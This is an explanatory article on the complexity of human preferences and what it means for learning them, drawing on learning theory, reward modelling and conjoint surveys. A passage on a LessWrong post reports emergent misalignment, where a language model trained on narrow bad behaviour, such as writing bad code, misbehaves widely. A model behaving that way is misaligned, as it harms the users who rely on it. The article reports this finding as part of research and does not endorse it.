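# How complex human preferences are in practice, and what that means for learning them

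## What it means for a preference to be simple or complex

A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, such as one flat over another or a short answer over a long one. Economists, psychologists and market researchers try to predict such choices from the properties of the options, and often need only a few properties to succeed. Developers of AI systems also try to predict choices. They show people pairs of answers from a language model, ask which is better, and fit a statistical model to the replies. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well on the statistical model.

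How well a machine can learn someone's preferences depends on how complicated those preferences are. If three or four properties settle most choices, a machine could learn what the person wants from a modest number of examples. If the real rule is long and full of exceptions, the same examples will reveal only a small part of it, and the machine may go wrong in unfamiliar cases. "Complicated" has several meanings, though, and a preference can be complicated in one sense and quite simple in another.

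Researchers use "attribute" for a property on which options differ and "levels" for the values it can take. For flats, rent is an attribute, and $2,400 a month is one of its levels.

### From choices to a utility function

A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for options the person likes better. Such a function does not always exist, but *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) cites a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu that guarantees one if preferences are complete (the person can rank any two options), transitive (anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c) and continuous (roughly, a tiny change in an option never makes its rank jump).

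People do not reliably meet conditions like these. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert argues that hardly any of the related axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern hold for judgments of AI answers. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Modellers use utility functions anyway, largely because one number per option is easy to fit and optimise.

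A fixed ranking also leaves no room for inconsistency, so modellers add an element of chance: the option with the higher utility wins more often, but not every time. The most common version is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

where u(a) is the utility of option a and exp is the exponential function. Economists call this the logit model. In machine learning it usually goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry model, and it is the standard basis for a reward model, meaning a model trained on human comparisons to score an AI system's outputs.

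Suppose a renter loses half a unit of utility for every extra $100 of monthly rent, and half a unit for every extra ten minutes of commuting. Flat a is $300 cheaper than flat b but ten minutes further from work. The difference in utility is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, that the renter takes flat a. With a difference of zero the renter is equally likely to take either flat, and with a difference of 3 the probability of taking flat a rises to 0.95. Researchers normally work in the other direction, observing the choices and looking for the utilities that make those choices most probable.

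The 73% could describe one renter who wavers, or a hundred renters of whom 73 firmly prefer flat a. In Access Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden recalls that he developed the logit model for economics by starting from the second picture, in which tastes vary across a population and people switch at different tipping points as costs change. Pooled data with only one answer from each person can't distinguish between the two.

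The formula allows u to take any form. Enke (2024), in *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics*, writes it as a weighted sum, U = Σ γᵢuᵢ(yᵢ), where yᵢ is the outcome on one dimension, uᵢ is how much the person values that outcome, and γᵢ is the weight of the dimension. The renter's function above has this form, with two terms. But u could also be a rule so complex that nobody could write it down in a year, and people who disagree about how complex preferences are disagree about which form u takes.

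### Five kinds of complexity

The simplest measure of a preference's complexity is the number of attributes that matter to the person. A listing for a flat may have forty attributes, from floor area to the colour of the front door. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026), an audit of AI housing recommendations in New York, opens with a renter who has only three requirements, which are a budget of $2,800, one bedroom and a commute of at most forty-five minutes. Yao and colleagues assume that most preferences depend on only a few attributes, and give the example of a smartphone buyer who looks at price, camera and interface and hardly notices the rest. They work out how much less data a learner needs if this assumption is true, but do not try to show that it is.

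Effective dimensionality is a useful measure of complexity. It is the smallest number of attributes or factors that predicts choices nearly as well as the best available model, and it depends on the options as well as on the person. In a city where every cheap flat is far from the centre, rent falls as the commute gets longer, so a model that uses only one of them will predict choices almost as well as a model that uses both. The renter still cares about both, and their choices would show it if a cheap flat became available next to the office.

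Attributes can also interact. Renters value a lift on the fifth floor and ignore it on the ground floor. An additive model can't capture this, because it adds up a separate contribution from each attribute, so a lift is worth the same in every flat. With ten yes-or-no attributes, an additive model needs only ten weights, while a table that allows for every interaction needs 1,024 entries, one for each combination. Interactions may also turn out to be slight. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that effort dominated people's preferences about AI help with email in every group of users. Urgency had almost no effect on its own, and combining it with effort or with the sender made little difference either.

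An option's value may also change with context. The logit formula gives flat a the same utility whichever other flats are available and however the agent words the advertisement. But the other options, the wording or the situation can change someone's preference between two options, which researchers call a context effect. A rule that has to include such effects is longer than one that does not.

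People could each have intricate preferences and still differ from one another in only a few respects. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested this on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. The model described each person with four numbers, estimated from as few as 10 to 20 judgments, and used them to predict that person's other judgments. For faces, it was enough to let people put more or less emphasis on the same qualities. For artworks, some people had opposite tastes. On the scale from abstract to figurative, 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the population, though far fewer did when a different group rated the same works. Renters probably show both patterns. Nearly all want lower rent but differ in how much they want it, whereas a busy street attracts some and repels others.

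The short profile improved predictions less than one might hope. For facial attractiveness, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from 0.590 with the population average to 0.622 with the personal profile. The gain is reliable, but the profile still misses much of a person's taste.

The last kind of complexity is in the attributes themselves, which can be hard to define. Bedrooms are easy to count, but "quiet" is harder to define and "a good area" is harder still, although each takes up one line on the renter's list. Honesty is also a single attribute of an answer, yet a definition has to cover statements that are literally true but misleading, sincere mistakes, and omissions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make the same point about "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive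 and a third actionable. These raters will seem to have different values when they are defining the word differently. Asking each of them again won't reveal the problem, because each uses the word consistently.

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had a language model infer the reasons behind people's choices between chatbot answers. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, and 21 categories covered more than 89% of them. Having so few categories makes preferences look simple, but "clarity" alone contains 474 of the finer preferences, and the meaning of "concise" depends on the topic. In computing, for example, it partly means compact code.

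A renter who decides by rent and neighbourhood alone has an effective dimensionality of two, and a few dozen choices might reveal the two weights. A machine that has learned those weights still cannot score a street it has never seen, because most of what the renter knows goes into judging the neighbourhood, and the weights don't include that knowledge.

### How much of a choice anyone could predict

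People may answer the same question differently when asked twice. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, participants who faced one of their earlier choices again chose the same option 70.8% of the time. The choices were designed to be close, and reversal rates of up to a third are common in such experiments. Judgments of AI answers are no more consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

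This inconsistency sets a noise ceiling, the best accuracy that any model could reach. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a neuroscience methods paper, describes it as the performance of the true model, the one that generated the data.

The repeat rate gives a rough estimate of the highest accuracy a model could reach. Suppose that on every pair a person favours one answer with the same probability p, and decides afresh each time. The chance of two matching replies is then p² + (1 − p)². Setting that equal to 0.68 gives p = 0.8, so a model that always predicts the favoured answer would be right 80% of the time. If some pairs are obvious and others are near coin tosses, the same repeat rate implies a lower ceiling, possibly as low as 68%. Seventy-five comparisons is a small sample, so none of these figures is firm, but a model with 75% accuracy on such data might be close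 to the highest accuracy possible.

The ceiling is also higher for a model that has information about the person. Snoek, Jack and colleagues (2023), in *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions*, compared models that predict which emotion people read in different facial movements, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. The models averaged 0.68 against a ceiling of 0.88, so they achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over guessing. The ceiling was below 1 because people label the same movements differently, and a model that makes the same prediction for everyone cannot be right for all of them.

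Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turned this comparison into a formula. They point out that 55% accuracy would be a striking success in predicting whether a stock rises and a dismal failure in predicting the movement of the Earth. So they measure a model's completeness:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)

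One study tested models of preference on the sums that 179 students said they would accept in place of 50 different lotteries. The naive rule, that people value a lottery at its average payout, had an error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a model with four adjustable numbers in which people misjudge probabilities and may treat gains and losses differently, had an error of 67.38. The lowest achievable error, estimated from the average answer to each lottery, was 65.58. Cumulative prospect theory is therefore 95% complete, meaning that it achieves 95% of the possible reduction in error from the naive rule. Standard expected utility theory is 11% complete on the same data.

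*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports that a single model captures over 90% of the predictable variation in choices between lotteries and between earlier and later payments, but only 70% when the options have several attributes. These percentages are calculated as if everyone were one representative person, so a model could score 100% without explaining how people differ.

### Simple preferences, or narrow tests

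Even a completeness score depends on the options tested. Fudenberg and colleagues stress that all 50 lotteries had just two possible outcomes, so 95% completeness on them does not guarantee the same for lotteries with more. In their work on games, a model of how people play an unfamiliar game was 68% complete on games with no plainly inferior moves, but 97% complete on games where one move did much better than the others against a random opponent.

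Lo counts a housing listing as strictly dominated if the same pool contains another that is cheaper, has a shorter commute and has at least as many bedrooms. Random picks from Lo's pools were dominated 55.1% of the time. Almost any model would score well on a test that paired dominated listings with the ones that dominate them, because every renter who likes low rent, short commutes and space would choose the same way, however they weigh the three.

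Even a careful survey can miss complexity in people's preferences if it tests a narrow range of options. Krueger, Rashidi and Dixit (2019), in *Autonomous Driving and Residential Location Preferences*, asked 512 Sydney commuters to choose between pairs of homes described by seven housing attributes, along with a way of getting to work. To keep the choices realistic, they set the housing cost at 95%, 100% or 105% of a figure based on what each person already paid. They also used a main-effects design, which estimates what each attribute contributes by itself and is poorly suited to detecting interactions. Both decisions are sensible for a study of commuting. But a renter who would refuse to pay more than 20% above their current rent would never have reached that limit in this survey, so a linear model could fit the answers very well and still be badly wrong about a 30% rent rise.

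This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the options a model was fitted on and the options it is later applied to. Researchers call the new options out of distribution. In the terms of Fudenberg and colleagues, the rule that links options to choices stays fixed, while the analyst decides which options people see. A simple model may match the rule closely over the range the analyst picked but differ from it elsewhere.

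There are two ways to read the evidence that a few attributes predict choices well. The first is that human preferences really are simple, at least in the number of attributes and how they combine, so a learner that fits modest data well has found the rule. The second is that preferences only look simple on the options tested, because the options varied little, their attributes were correlated, or people took shortcuts on a question that didn't matter much to them. Enke's review gives some support to the last of these explanations. It collects evidence that people simplify when they process information, so the preferences their choices reveal can differ from their true ones. Enke also says explicitly that people's preferences need not be as simple as the standard economic model assumes.

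A good fit doesn't show which of these readings is right, even when it reaches the noise ceiling. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that a model at the ceiling merely can't be rejected with the data at hand. The readings differ in what they predict for new options. Suppose a model is fitted on ordinary flats, and then rents double, cheap flats appear in the centre, or a computer searches thousands of listings for the highest predicted score. The model should still work if preferences are simple, and fail if they only look simple.

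## What a limit on complexity gives a learner

A program that learns from examples has to choose among the rules that might explain them. If it considers every conceivable rule, many will fit the examples perfectly and still disagree about the next case. Restricting it to a short list of rules lets a modest number of examples eliminate nearly all the wrong ones. Anyone who trains such a program on a person's choices hopes that the bounded-complexity assumption holds, meaning that the person's preferences belong to a small, specified class of rules and can therefore be identified from limited data. Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much data a learner needs, can quantify how much this assumption helps.

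### Counting the rules

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove the basic result. Suppose a learner considers |H| rules, one of which is exactly right, and picks any rule that fits all of m randomly drawn examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same source, provided that

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

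To prove the formula, call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of examples. A bad rule matches one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them matches all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

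Suppose a renter judges flats by 16 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether there is a lift or a balcony, which allow 2^16, or 65,536, different profiles. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the learner may misjudge up to 10% of new flats, with up to a 5% chance of missing that standard.

| Class of rules | Number of rules | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| One checklist of up to four conditions | 34,112 | 135 |
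| A lexicographic order | at most 16! × 2^16, about 1.4 × 10^18 | 448 |
| Any rule at all | 2^65,536 | 454,291 |

A renter with a checklist accepts a flat only if it meets every condition. A renter with a lexicographic order compares two flats on the most important attribute and moves to the next only if they tie. To learn a lexicographic order, the learner has to find the order of the attributes and the preferred direction on each. Its examples are comparisons between two flats rather than decisions to accept or reject a single flat.

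For an arbitrary rule, the formula gives a number of examples larger than the number of profiles, so the renter might as well judge every flat. The formula overestimates how many are needed, but learning is still hard when any rule is possible, because verdicts on some flats give no information about the others. The learner will be wrong on about half of the profiles it hasn't seen, so it must see 80% of all profiles to get the error down to 10%. That takes about 105,000 random draws if every profile is equally common.

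The number of rules enters the formula only through its logarithm, so doubling that number adds only seven examples. The lexicographic class has about 40 trillion times as many rules as the checklist class but requires a little over three times as many examples. Letting the renter accept flats that pass either of two checklists raises the number of examples required from 135 to about 232. Accuracy has a larger effect, because halving ε doubles the number of examples.

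Seven examples per doubling also means seven examples per bit needed to write the rule down. A finite class can still be impractically large. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the class of all rules that a C++ program of up to a billion bits could implement, which by this formula would require about seven billion examples.

Real renters contradict themselves, so there may be no rule on the list that fits all their answers. The learner can still look for a rule that does nearly as well as the best one on the list, which theorists call agnostic learning. The standard bound on the number of examples is then 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², or about 2,800 for the checklists instead of 135. The guarantee is also weaker, because it only puts the learner's accuracy within ten percentage points of the best checklist's, which may itself be low.

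### When there are infinitely many rules

A renter's limit on rent could be any amount, so there are infinitely many possible rules and the counting formula is useless. A limit is still easy to learn because it makes some patterns of answers impossible once there are two flats. A renter with a limit might accept or reject a single $2,000 flat, but cannot accept a $2,400 flat and reject an otherwise identical one at $2,000.

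The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this. It is the size of the largest set of examples for which every possible pattern of answers matches some rule in the class. For rent limits, it is 1. In the worst case, the number of examples a learner needs grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

Schmitt and Martignon (2006) prove in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* that lexicographic orders over n yes-or-no attributes have a VC dimension of exactly n. Suppose a renter answers n questions, each comparing two flats that differ on a single attribute, with a different attribute each time. Any pattern of answers is possible, because the preference on each attribute can run either way, so the VC dimension is at least n. It is at most n because every lexicographic order is also a weighted sum with steeply falling weights, and rules that compare options by a weighted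 sum of n attributes have a VC dimension of n. With weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, each attribute outweighs all the later ones together.

So, measured by VC dimension, a renter who decides on the first attribute that differs is no easier to learn about than one who weighs all 16, even though the first renter's rule is easy to apply. Knowing in advance which value of each attribute the renter prefers barely helps, because the order of importance alone still gives a VC dimension of at least n − 1 for n attributes.

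Finding the right order can also take a great deal of computation. Schmitt and Martignon show that if some order fits every answer, a simple method finds it by repeatedly choosing the attribute that makes the fewest mistakes on the comparisons still undecided. If no order fits perfectly, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it efficiently as the number of attributes grows unless P = NP. A computer can solve the problem exactly for 16 attributes, but with several hundred it would probably have to approximate.

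Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, interpret the VC dimension in another way. They imagine a theorist who designs a questionnaire to support a favourite theory, and an editor who suspects that no answers could have contradicted it. The editor is right about some questionnaires with no more questions than the VC dimension, but about none that are longer. If the theory could have fit any answers, then fitting it to the actual ones doesn't help a learner predict the next answer.

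They apply this to choices whose payoff depends on an uncertain state of the world. Expected utility theory, in which a person gives each state one probability, has a VC dimension that grows linearly with the number of states. With ten states, 11 questions are enough to rule out a rigged test. But many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, in patterns that no set of probabilities can explain. Choquet expected utility allows for this by giving every combination of states its own weight, but ruling out a rigged test then takes more than 250 questions with ten states and more than 180,000 with twenty. Max-min expected utility, in which a person considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that gives it the lowest expected utility, has an infinite VC dimension with three or more states.

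Economists developed the two richer theories because people violate the simple one. A learner that allows for this behaviour may need far more data, or extra restrictions that keep the class small. Basu and Echenique point out that such restrictions would help, and so would knowing precisely how the questions were chosen.

### Learning from purchases and menus

Economists have long inferred preferences from what people buy, but for most of that time they asked whether some utility function could explain past purchases. Predicting future purchases is harder. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, illustrate the difference with a theorem of Sydney Afriat. If some utility function that increases with every good can explain a finite record of purchases, then so can a well-behaved one with diminishing returns. Assuming diminishing returns therefore rules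 out no further records and doesn't help the learner.

They also report a 2006 result by Beigman and Vohra. The class of all utility functions that increase with every good has infinite fat-shattering dimension, a counterpart of the VC dimension for numerical predictions. Without a further restriction, no finite number of observed purchases can guarantee useful predictions in every environment. Beigman and Vohra found that limiting how abruptly purchases can jump makes learning possible.

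Zadimoghaddam and Roth impose a stronger restriction and get a practical algorithm. They assume that each good has a fixed value per unit and that a shopper buys whatever offers the most value per dollar until the money runs out. If the shopper takes more coffee than tea when coffee costs twice as much, a unit of coffee must be worth at least twice as much as a unit of tea. Every purchase narrows the possible ratios between the goods' values. The number of purchases needed grows roughly with the square of the number of goods, and *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* later reduced this to roughly the number of goods.

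Consistency alone can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs when the options are few and fixed. Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, considers someone who chooses from menus drawn from a set of N options. The number of possible menus doubles with every option added. But if the person always picks the available option that comes highest in a single ranking, a number of examples proportional to N is enough to predict most of their choices.

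In an earlier working paper, Kalai (2001) conjectured that choices which genuinely combine the preferences of a large society are never learnable in this sense. That would be a problem for developers who pool many people's judgments. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, a theoretical analysis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), also finds that a wide range of values makes learning harder. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

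### Many attributes, few of which matter

Most reward models compute a weighted sum of features, which a neural network may supply. With d features and n comparisons, the best achievable error in the estimated utilities shrinks like d/n, so twice as many features require twice as much data for the same error. Yao and colleagues show that if only k of the weights are nonzero, the best achievable rate is k log(d/k)/n, even if nobody knows in advance which k they are. If ten of 1,000 features matter, k log(d/k) is about 46, while d is 1,000. The saving in data is therefore large, though not exactly twentyfold, because the constants in the two rates differ.

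Trying every set of k features achieves this rate but takes too long. A practical alternative is to penalise the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Yao and colleagues prove that this does nearly as well, provided the relevant features aren't too strongly correlated in the comparisons.

The researchers tested the penalty on a small language model with 2,048 features, training only the final weights. Accuracy rose by at least 3%. On one dataset, the method kept about 4.5% of the features when it had 800 comparisons and about 7.5% when it had 3,200. The researchers set the penalty to weaken as the data grew, so these figures don't show how many things people care about. When they trained the whole network, accuracy rose by only 0.9%.

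People can also tell a learner which attributes matter to them. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tested this with choices between mushrooms and between flights. If someone says that only colour and shape decided their choice, the learner treats the preference as unchanged when the two mushrooms' weights are swapped, and adds the swapped pair to its data. For two flats that differ on all 16 attributes, a renter who names two of them has in effect answered 16,384 comparisons, one for each combination of swaps among the other 14. The method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons, and people did not find it significantly more work. It fails if people misreport their reasons or if their preference doesn't break down into attributes. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring separately about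 colour, size or bounce.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the most optimistic count of the examples needed. If utility is exactly a weighted sum of p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen examples can be enough to learn it, so 17 flats could be enough for the renter's 16 attributes. Each comparison must include precisely how strong the preference is, and the paper warns that in practice nobody knows whether the weighted sum is correct or which examples to choose.

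A learner cannot discover some facts about preferences from pairwise comparisons, however many it collects. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that a learner can use choices of the best of three options, but not choices between two, to determine whether the appeal of different options rises and falls together.

### The argument for a low-dimensional bottleneck

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this kind of reasoning to human values as a whole. It argues that the inconsistency of human values, often cited as a reason AI systems will struggle to learn them, may be a good sign. On this account, evolution had to steer behaviour through a few narrow channels in the brain so that small genetic changes could have local effects. Passing motivation through these channels loses information and produces inconsistency, but it leaves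 fewer dimensions to learn.

The numbers in the post come from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting a learner watches an expert perform a task, such as driving, and assumes that the expert is trying to maximise a weighted sum of k known features. These might include whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane. The learner then looks for a way of acting that scores almost as well as the expert on the expert's own unknown weights. Abbeel and Ng prove that it suffices to watch m demonstrations, where

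m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

and γ is a discount factor that sets how far ahead the task looks. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to about ten steps and 0.99 to about a hundred.

The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. For the shorter horizon, the formula gives 1.2 million demonstrations if values have ten dimensions and 212 million if they have 1,000. For the longer horizon, it gives 120 million and 21 billion. According to the post, "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, but reducing that number by a factor of about 200 might make the problem solvable.

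The post misreads the theorem. Abbeel and Ng show that a certain number of demonstrations is enough, but the post treats that number as the minimum a learner needs. If it were the minimum, ten-dimensional values would also be very hard to learn, because they would require 120 million demonstrations.

The factor of 200 also depends on a loose step in the bound. Abbeel and Ng assume that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so if the learner matches the expert's average on every feature to within ε, the weighted total is also within ε, however many features there are. A learner that matches the features one by one therefore doesn't need the factor k at the front of the formula. Without it, the bound for the shorter horizon is about 120,000 demonstrations for ten dimensions and 212,000 for 1,000, a ratio of less than two. The ratio would grow again if the weights added up to more for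 people with more values, but the formula does not show that they do.

The d/n rate for weighted sums gives better support for the post's main intuition. It is a limit on every possible method, so in that setting a learner does need more data when more features matter. But all of these results assume that the learner already has a list of the features. Abbeel and Ng allow for some error in that list. If the true reward differs from every weighted sum of the listed features, the learner's loss grows only in proportion to the largest discrepancy. This helps if the list is nearly complete, but much less if it leaves out something important.

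Some commenters on the post disagreed about what counts as a dimension. One cited emergent misalignment as further support. In emergent misalignment, training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing bad code, makes it behave badly in many other ways. A few directions in the model's internal activity often control the effect, so the commenter suggested that the model represents morality in a very small space. Another replied that a direction isn't a short description of goodness. A model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction only works because the rest of the model already encodes what an elephant is.

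The first commenter largely accepted this, but answered that the full description can't be unlimited either, since a model of about eight gigabytes contains a decent approximation of goodness along with everything else it has learned. That limit is very high. Under the counting formula, at seven examples per bit, picking out one model of that size from scratch would take over 400 billion examples. Developers avoid needing that many because the model learns most of its concepts from ordinary text before any training on preferences. Human comparisons then only have to locate a direction among those concepts, and a small amount of data may be enough if the concepts are the right ones.

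A further objection was that simple reward circuits in the brain can train a mind with complicated values, because the mind also absorbs detail from a lifetime of experience. So even if genes can carry only a little information about behaviour, that would not prove that the resulting values are simple.

The post suggests testing whether predictions stop improving much after around 150 comparisons, as they should if values have about ten dimensions. The result would be worth knowing, but it would measure only effective dimensionality, which depends on the questions asked.

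### What the guarantees assume

Each guarantee of accuracy requires the true preference to belong to the class, or at least lie close to something in it. If the renter's rule is not a checklist, no checklist learned from 135 examples will match it exactly, and agnostic learning guarantees only the closest match among the checklists.

The guarantees also require the learner to be tested on options from the same distribution as those it learned from, so they do not cover distribution shift. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) defines a reward model's accuracy relative to a particular distribution of test pairs. Yao and colleagues measure error on the same pairs the learner was given. Abbeel and Ng's learner has to match the expert in the environment where the expert acted, and they say it may never recover the expert's actual reward. A learner whose reward weights differ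 from the expert's can therefore drive like the expert on one road but not on another.

An error rate of 10% is also an average, and the formula doesn't require the errors to be spread evenly. Suppose one flat in twenty in the training data has no windows. The learner could misjudge all of them and still have an error rate well below 10%. If a developer then fills the city with cheap windowless flats, the same rule could be wrong about nearly all of the new listings, despite the guarantee.

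## How people weigh attributes in conjoint studies

Theorists who prove such guarantees assume that someone has already listed the attributes that matter, but market researchers have to write the list themselves. In a conjoint study, they describe products by a handful of attributes, ask people to choose between the products, and work out from the choices how much each attribute counts. The method dates from the 1960s, and political scientists now also use it to study candidates and policies. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 14,000 conjoint surveys a year.

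### From a list of attributes to a predicted choice

Suppose a researcher wants to predict which flats renters will take. The researcher first chooses the attributes and their levels, often after interviewing a few renters. In this example, they are rent ($2,000, $2,400 or $2,800), commute (20, 40 or 60 minutes) and size (studio, one bedroom or two).

These levels make 27 possible flats, which researchers call profiles. An orthogonal design needs only nine. Each rent appears once with each commute and once with each size, and each commute appears once with each size. Rent and commute are then uncorrelated, so the researcher can separate their effects, which is often impossible with real listings. But nine profiles allow only eight independent comparisons, and the effects of the three attributes use up six. Estimating how each pair of attributes interacts would take 12 more, so the researcher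 has to assume that the interactions are negligible. If they aren't, they will distort the other estimates.

Political scientists usually draw each attribute's level at random instead and show different profiles to different people. With enough respondents, every combination of levels appears many times, so researchers can detect interactions.

Respondents then see two or more profiles side by side and pick one, typically five to fifteen times. In *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments*, people completed up to 30 of these tasks with only a slight increase in careless answering.

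The researcher then fits the logit formula to the choices to estimate each level's part-worth, which is how much that level contributes to an option's total value. Only differences between part-worths affect choices, so researchers often make the part-worths within each attribute add up to zero. The results below are invented and use the same weights for rent and commute as the earlier renter example.

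| Attribute | Part-worth of each level |
|---|---|
| Rent | $2,000: 2.0; $2,400: 0; $2,800: −2.0 |
| Commute | 20 minutes: 1.0; 40 minutes: 0; 60 minutes: −1.0 |
| Size | studio: −1.2; one bedroom: 0.2; two bedrooms: 1.0 |

Three flats come on the market. Flat a costs $2,400, is 20 minutes from work and has one bedroom, so its value is 0 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2. Flat b costs $2,000, is an hour away and has two bedrooms, so its value is 2.0 − 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0. Flat c costs $2,800, is 20 minutes away and has two bedrooms, so its value is −2.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 0. The logit share of each flat is the exponential of its value divided by the sum of all three exponentials. The exponentials are 3.32, 7.39 and 1, so the model predicts that 28% of renters will choose flat a, 63% flat b and 9% flat c.

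Researchers can also use part-worths to price an attribute. A second bedroom adds 0.8 to utility and a $400 cut in monthly rent adds 2.0, so the second bedroom is worth about $160 a month.

Market researchers often report an attribute's importance as the gap between its best and worst part-worths, divided by the sum of the gaps for all attributes. Rent's gap is 4.0 out of a total of 8.2, so its importance is 49%. If the researcher had offered the same renters only rents between $2,300 and $2,500, rent's gap would have been 1.0 and its importance 19%.

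Fifteen choices are rarely enough to estimate six independent numbers for one person. Pooling everybody's answers provides plenty of data, but it yields an average that may not match any actual renter. Hierarchical Bayes, a common compromise, estimates each person's part-worths while assuming that everyone's part-worths come from a shared distribution, usually a bell curve. Suppose that, based on one renter's answers alone, a second bedroom is worth 3, with a standard error of 1, while the population averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The method weights each figure by one over its variance, which gives the renter's figure a weight of 1 and the population average a weight of 4. The estimate for this renter is (3 + 4 × 0.8)/5, or about 1.2. If the renter answered more questions, their answers would count for more.

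To test the model, the researcher holds back a few of each person's choices, fits the part-worths to the rest, and counts how many of the held-out choices the model predicts correctly. This catches a model that has only memorised the answers. The test is otherwise easy, because the held-out flats have the same three rents and three commutes as the others.

### How many attributes people use

Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026) point out in a review that researchers who fit these models generally assume people consider every attribute in the table. Ignoring one or more attributes is called attribute non-attendance. Lew and Whitehead warn in *Attribute Non-attendance in Choice Experiments of Marine Ecosystem Goods and Services* that it can bias both the estimated weights and the estimates of what people would pay.

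Researchers can detect ignored attributes in two ways. They can ask people which attributes they ignored, but people may not remember or may never have noticed. Or they can fit a model in which some fraction of people give an attribute no weight, and infer that fraction from the choices. The fraction is hard to estimate because a renter who cares slightly about the commute makes nearly the same choices as one who ignores it. People may also consider an attribute in some choices and ignore it in others.

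Even a reliable count of ignored attributes would not show why people ignore them. In *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments*, researchers asked respondents why, and some said the attribute made no difference to them. These people do have simpler preferences, and a weight of zero is correct for them. But a renter who skips the commute column to finish the survey sooner may still hate a long commute. The paper concludes that researchers should not treat everyone who reports ignoring an attribute the same way.

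Eye-tracking measures what people look at without relying on their memory. Researchers at a Duke University laboratory recorded where 122 people looked while each made 120 choices between presidential candidates. The tables had five, eight or eleven attributes and two or three candidates. When there was more to read, people read more but skipped a larger share of it. On average, they looked at about seven of the ten cells in the smallest table, equivalent to three and a half attributes per candidate, and about 15 of the 33 cells in the largest, equivalent to five attributes per candidate.

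Their choices hardly changed. Strong support for gun control, compared with strong opposition, made a candidate 52 percentage points more likely to be chosen in the smallest table and 46 points more likely in the largest. People tended to look most at the attributes that influenced them most, but the link was weak. The researchers ranked the attributes for each person by how often the person looked at them and by how much they affected the person's choices, and the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.32. Each ranking by influence came from only 20 choices, so the link looks weak partly because of estimation error. Meissner, Musalem and Huber found a similar link in 2016 with choices between coffee makers.

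The Duke result probably makes preferences look simpler than they would elsewhere. About 86% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and three policy positions dominated their choices. When people hold such strong and similar views, a few attributes will settle most contests. In the two eye-tracking experiments of *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity* (2018), with 109 and 117 participants, people skipped attributes and also ignored entire options, which is a form of screening.

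*Beyond the breaking point?* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) tested how many attributes people can cope with. Every table gave four core attributes of a US Senate candidate: party, age, and positions on same-sex marriage and health care. The researchers then added as many as 35 others, such as the name of a famous relative. An added attribute that hinted at a candidate's party could have changed the effect of party for reasons unrelated to overload. So the researchers first asked 2,489 people to guess the values of 16 possible additions from the core attributes, and kept the five that people couldn't guess. They chose the additional attributes for larger tables by judgment.

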